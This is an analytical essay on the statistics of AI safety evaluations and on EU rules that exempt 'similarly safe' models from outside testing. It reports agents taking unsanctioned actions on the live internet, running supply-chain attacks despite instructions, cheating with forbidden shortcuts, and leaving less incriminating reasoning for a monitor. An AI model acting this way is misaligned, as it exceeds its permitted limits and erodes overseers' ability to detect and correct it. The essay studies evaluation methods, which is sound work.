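The largest gap would be convincing even in a very small test, so the missing interval hardly matters there. The smaller gaps are harder to judge without one. Sol's failure rate in another row is 0.2%, which requires at least 400 runs, since one failure in 400 is 0.25%. If every row had about that many runs, the first two gaps would be clear, the third borderline and the last not significant. Repeated runs of the same task would provide less evidence than runs of different tasks.

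OpenAI gives 95% intervals in its table of fixed jailbreak prompts. But for harmful requests that combine text and images, it says that Astra's decline on hateful content "is not statistically significant" without naming a test or giving an interval beside that statement. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the data rule out a serious decline or the test was too small to detect one.

The choice of prompts also favours the new model. OpenAI built its main safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it designed the jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. It says it expects those models to score lower. Because the tests are drawn from past failures, the size of Astra's lead does not show how much safer it is in general.

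OpenAI also simulated Astra's use as a coding agent inside the company. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The absolute difference is about 7 flags per 10,000 tasks.

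Errors by the judge are a bigger concern here than chance, because the judge looked for misbehaviour in each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the judge caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. The counts don't show that its detection rate fell that far, but an interval calculated from them cannot rule it out.

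Anthropic's system cards have included a margin of error for at least some comparisons. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, compares Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Opus 4 on requests that break the company's usage policy. Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response 98.45% of the time in its standard mode, with a margin of ±0.46 points. That margin implies about 720 independent prompts if it is one standard error, or about 2,800 if it is a 95% interval. The figures for the model's extended-thinking mode imply almost the same two numbers, so readers cannot tell from these figures which reading is right.

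A new model can also score worse than its predecessor. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for the model, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. That drop means the share of harmful responses nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The difference would be statistically significant with at least 560 independent prompts for each model.

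In July 2026, Anthropic summarised its safety tests of Claude Opus 5 by saying that the model "performs comparably" to Claude Opus 4.8. That is a claim of equivalence, but the summary sentence gives no margin.

### Counting runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks. Each run involves many steps, and some comparisons use only about ten runs per model.

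One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* covers a May 2026 update in which Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10 in April. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide the nine completions at least this unevenly between two sets of ten runs 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 40 runs of each version.

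In AISI's first test of GPT-5.5, the model completed the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 in April. A difference of one run is almost no evidence of which model was more capable.

Ten runs can be enough to tell two models apart when the difference is extreme. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that on a harder AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The article does not give the number of Sol's attempts, but even three failures against 11 successes would have a p-value of 0.003. The results do not show which Astra model is better. The one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 76%, even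 with 11 successes out of 11, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be considerably better. Because of a set-up error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI intended, so their success rates are a poor guide to how they would perform in an attack from outside.

AISI has larger samples for cheating, meaning the use of forbidden shortcuts in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model had 475 independent runs, the standard error of a difference would be about 2.1 points, and the apparent fall and rise across the three releases could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview's 7.8% would be 3.1 standard errors below GPT-5.4's rate.

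A comparison between models can depend on whether it counts actions or runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 |
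| Runs with at least one such action | 9 | 1 |

If the actions were independent events, a split of 17 to 2 would have a p-value of about 0.002, allowing for the different numbers of runs. Counting each run once gives 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35, with a p-value of 0.02. This still overstates the evidence, because the runs influenced each other. AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If Mythos 5's nine runs counted as only three independent events, the p-value would be about 0.6.

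Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds, and a fair comparison would have to account for how many of those runs each model had. For these reasons, the counts are weak evidence about how much more often Mythos 5 goes out of bounds than Sol. The incident is no less serious, since a single run is enough to show that a model can behave this way.

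In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of three models in a simulation that put no real systems at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The article does not give the number of runs, which is needed to judge how strong the evidence is.

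If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The difference of 22.9 points would then have a 95% interval from about 8 to 38 points and an exact p-value of 0.006. If the numbers of runs differed, the results could instead be 7 attacks in 24 runs and 1 in 16, with a p-value of 0.11. Publishing the number of runs for each model would show which counts are correct.

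AISI's result is the opposite of one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both organisations had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and were testing whether an agent stays within its task. The new model looks much safer than its predecessor on one test and much less safe on the other, so a comparison with a reference model can depend on which of two reasonable tests the evaluator runs.

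### The European exemption for similar models

In the European Union, a comparison with a reference model can determine how much outside testing a new model receives. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments for AI companies that sign it. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these companies must have independent evaluators test a model unless they show that it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on comparable performance on benchmarks.

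Companies are expected to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this helps to reduce risks, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Wrongly judging a model to be similar could therefore remove both outside testing and some of the information that might have exposed the mistake.

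For any rule of this kind, much depends on how close the scores must be and on who bears the cost of uncertainty. Three invented rules show the range of possibilities:

- The lenient rule passes a candidate unless its failure rate is significantly higher than the reference's. This is one way to read the everyday phrase "within the margin of error".
- The simple rule passes a candidate if its measured failure rate is at most 1 point higher.
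- The strict rule is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, using the 95% interval.

If the difference between the two models has a standard error of 1 point, a candidate passes with the following probabilities.

| Candidate's true failure rate | Lenient rule | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points lower | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 85% |
| 1 point lower | 99.8% | 98% | 52% |
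| Same as the reference | 97.5% | 84% | 17% |
| 1 point higher | 83% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 points higher | 48% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 3 points higher | 15% | 2% | below 0.1% |

Under the simple rule, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse than the reference is exactly at the limit, so it passes half the time. One that is 2 points worse passes if the measured difference is at least one standard error smaller than the true difference, which happens by chance 16% of the time. The strict rule requires the candidate's measured failure rate to be at least 0.96 points lower than the reference's, so most equally safe candidates fail.

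If the models disagree on 5.2% of prompts, a standard error of 1 point requires about 520 independent prompts. With only 130, the standard error doubles to 2 points. A candidate that is 2 points worse than the reference model then passes the lenient rule 83% of the time and the simple rule 31% of the time. The chance that an equally safe candidate passes the strict rule falls from 17% to 7%.

Retesting weakens the simple rule further. If a developer could run three independent tests and submit the best result, a candidate 2 points worse than the reference model would pass 41% of the time. Small declines could also add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next one.

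### The case for a simple or a strict rule

The argument for the simple rule is cost and speed. A model that fails is not banned, but its developer loses the exemption and has to arrange an outside evaluation, which takes time and money and may reveal little if the new model is a minor update. With 520 prompts, the strict rule would require this evaluation for 83% of candidates that are exactly as safe as the reference. Outside evaluators might then spend most of their time on harmless updates and have less time for models with new capabilities.

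The argument for the strict rule is that it protects against a worse model. The developer chooses when to claim the exemption and usually knows more about the model than the regulator, so it is reasonable to make the developer supply the evidence. A wrongly exempted model may also reach many users before anyone outside the company examines it.

The better choice depends on how many candidates are actually worse. Suppose 100 models apply for the exemption, and each is either as safe as the reference or 2 points worse.

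| | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| *50 of the 100 are worse* | | |
| Unnecessary outside evaluations | 8 | 42 |
| Worse models exempted | 8 | 0.1 |
| *10 of the 100 are worse* | | |
| Unnecessary outside evaluations | 14 | 75 |
| Worse models exempted | 1.6 | below 0.1 |

When half the candidates are worse, the strict rule leads to about four unnecessary evaluations for each additional worse model it sends to an evaluator, and this rises to about 39 when only a tenth are worse. Whether the extra evaluations are justified depends on how severe the failures are. The calculation assumes that the outside evaluation would find the problem, which is uncertain if the evaluators use much the same tests as the developer.

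More prompts reduce the conflict between the rules. With about 4,100 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.36 points. The simple rule then exempts 99.8% of equally safe candidates, compared with 80% under the strict rule. It exempts only about one in 400 candidates that are 2 points worse, but still exempts half of those that are exactly 1 point worse. If a regulator can tolerate a decline of 1 point, it could keep the simple rule and set a minimum number of independent prompts. Otherwise, it should use the strict rule or choose a smaller margin.
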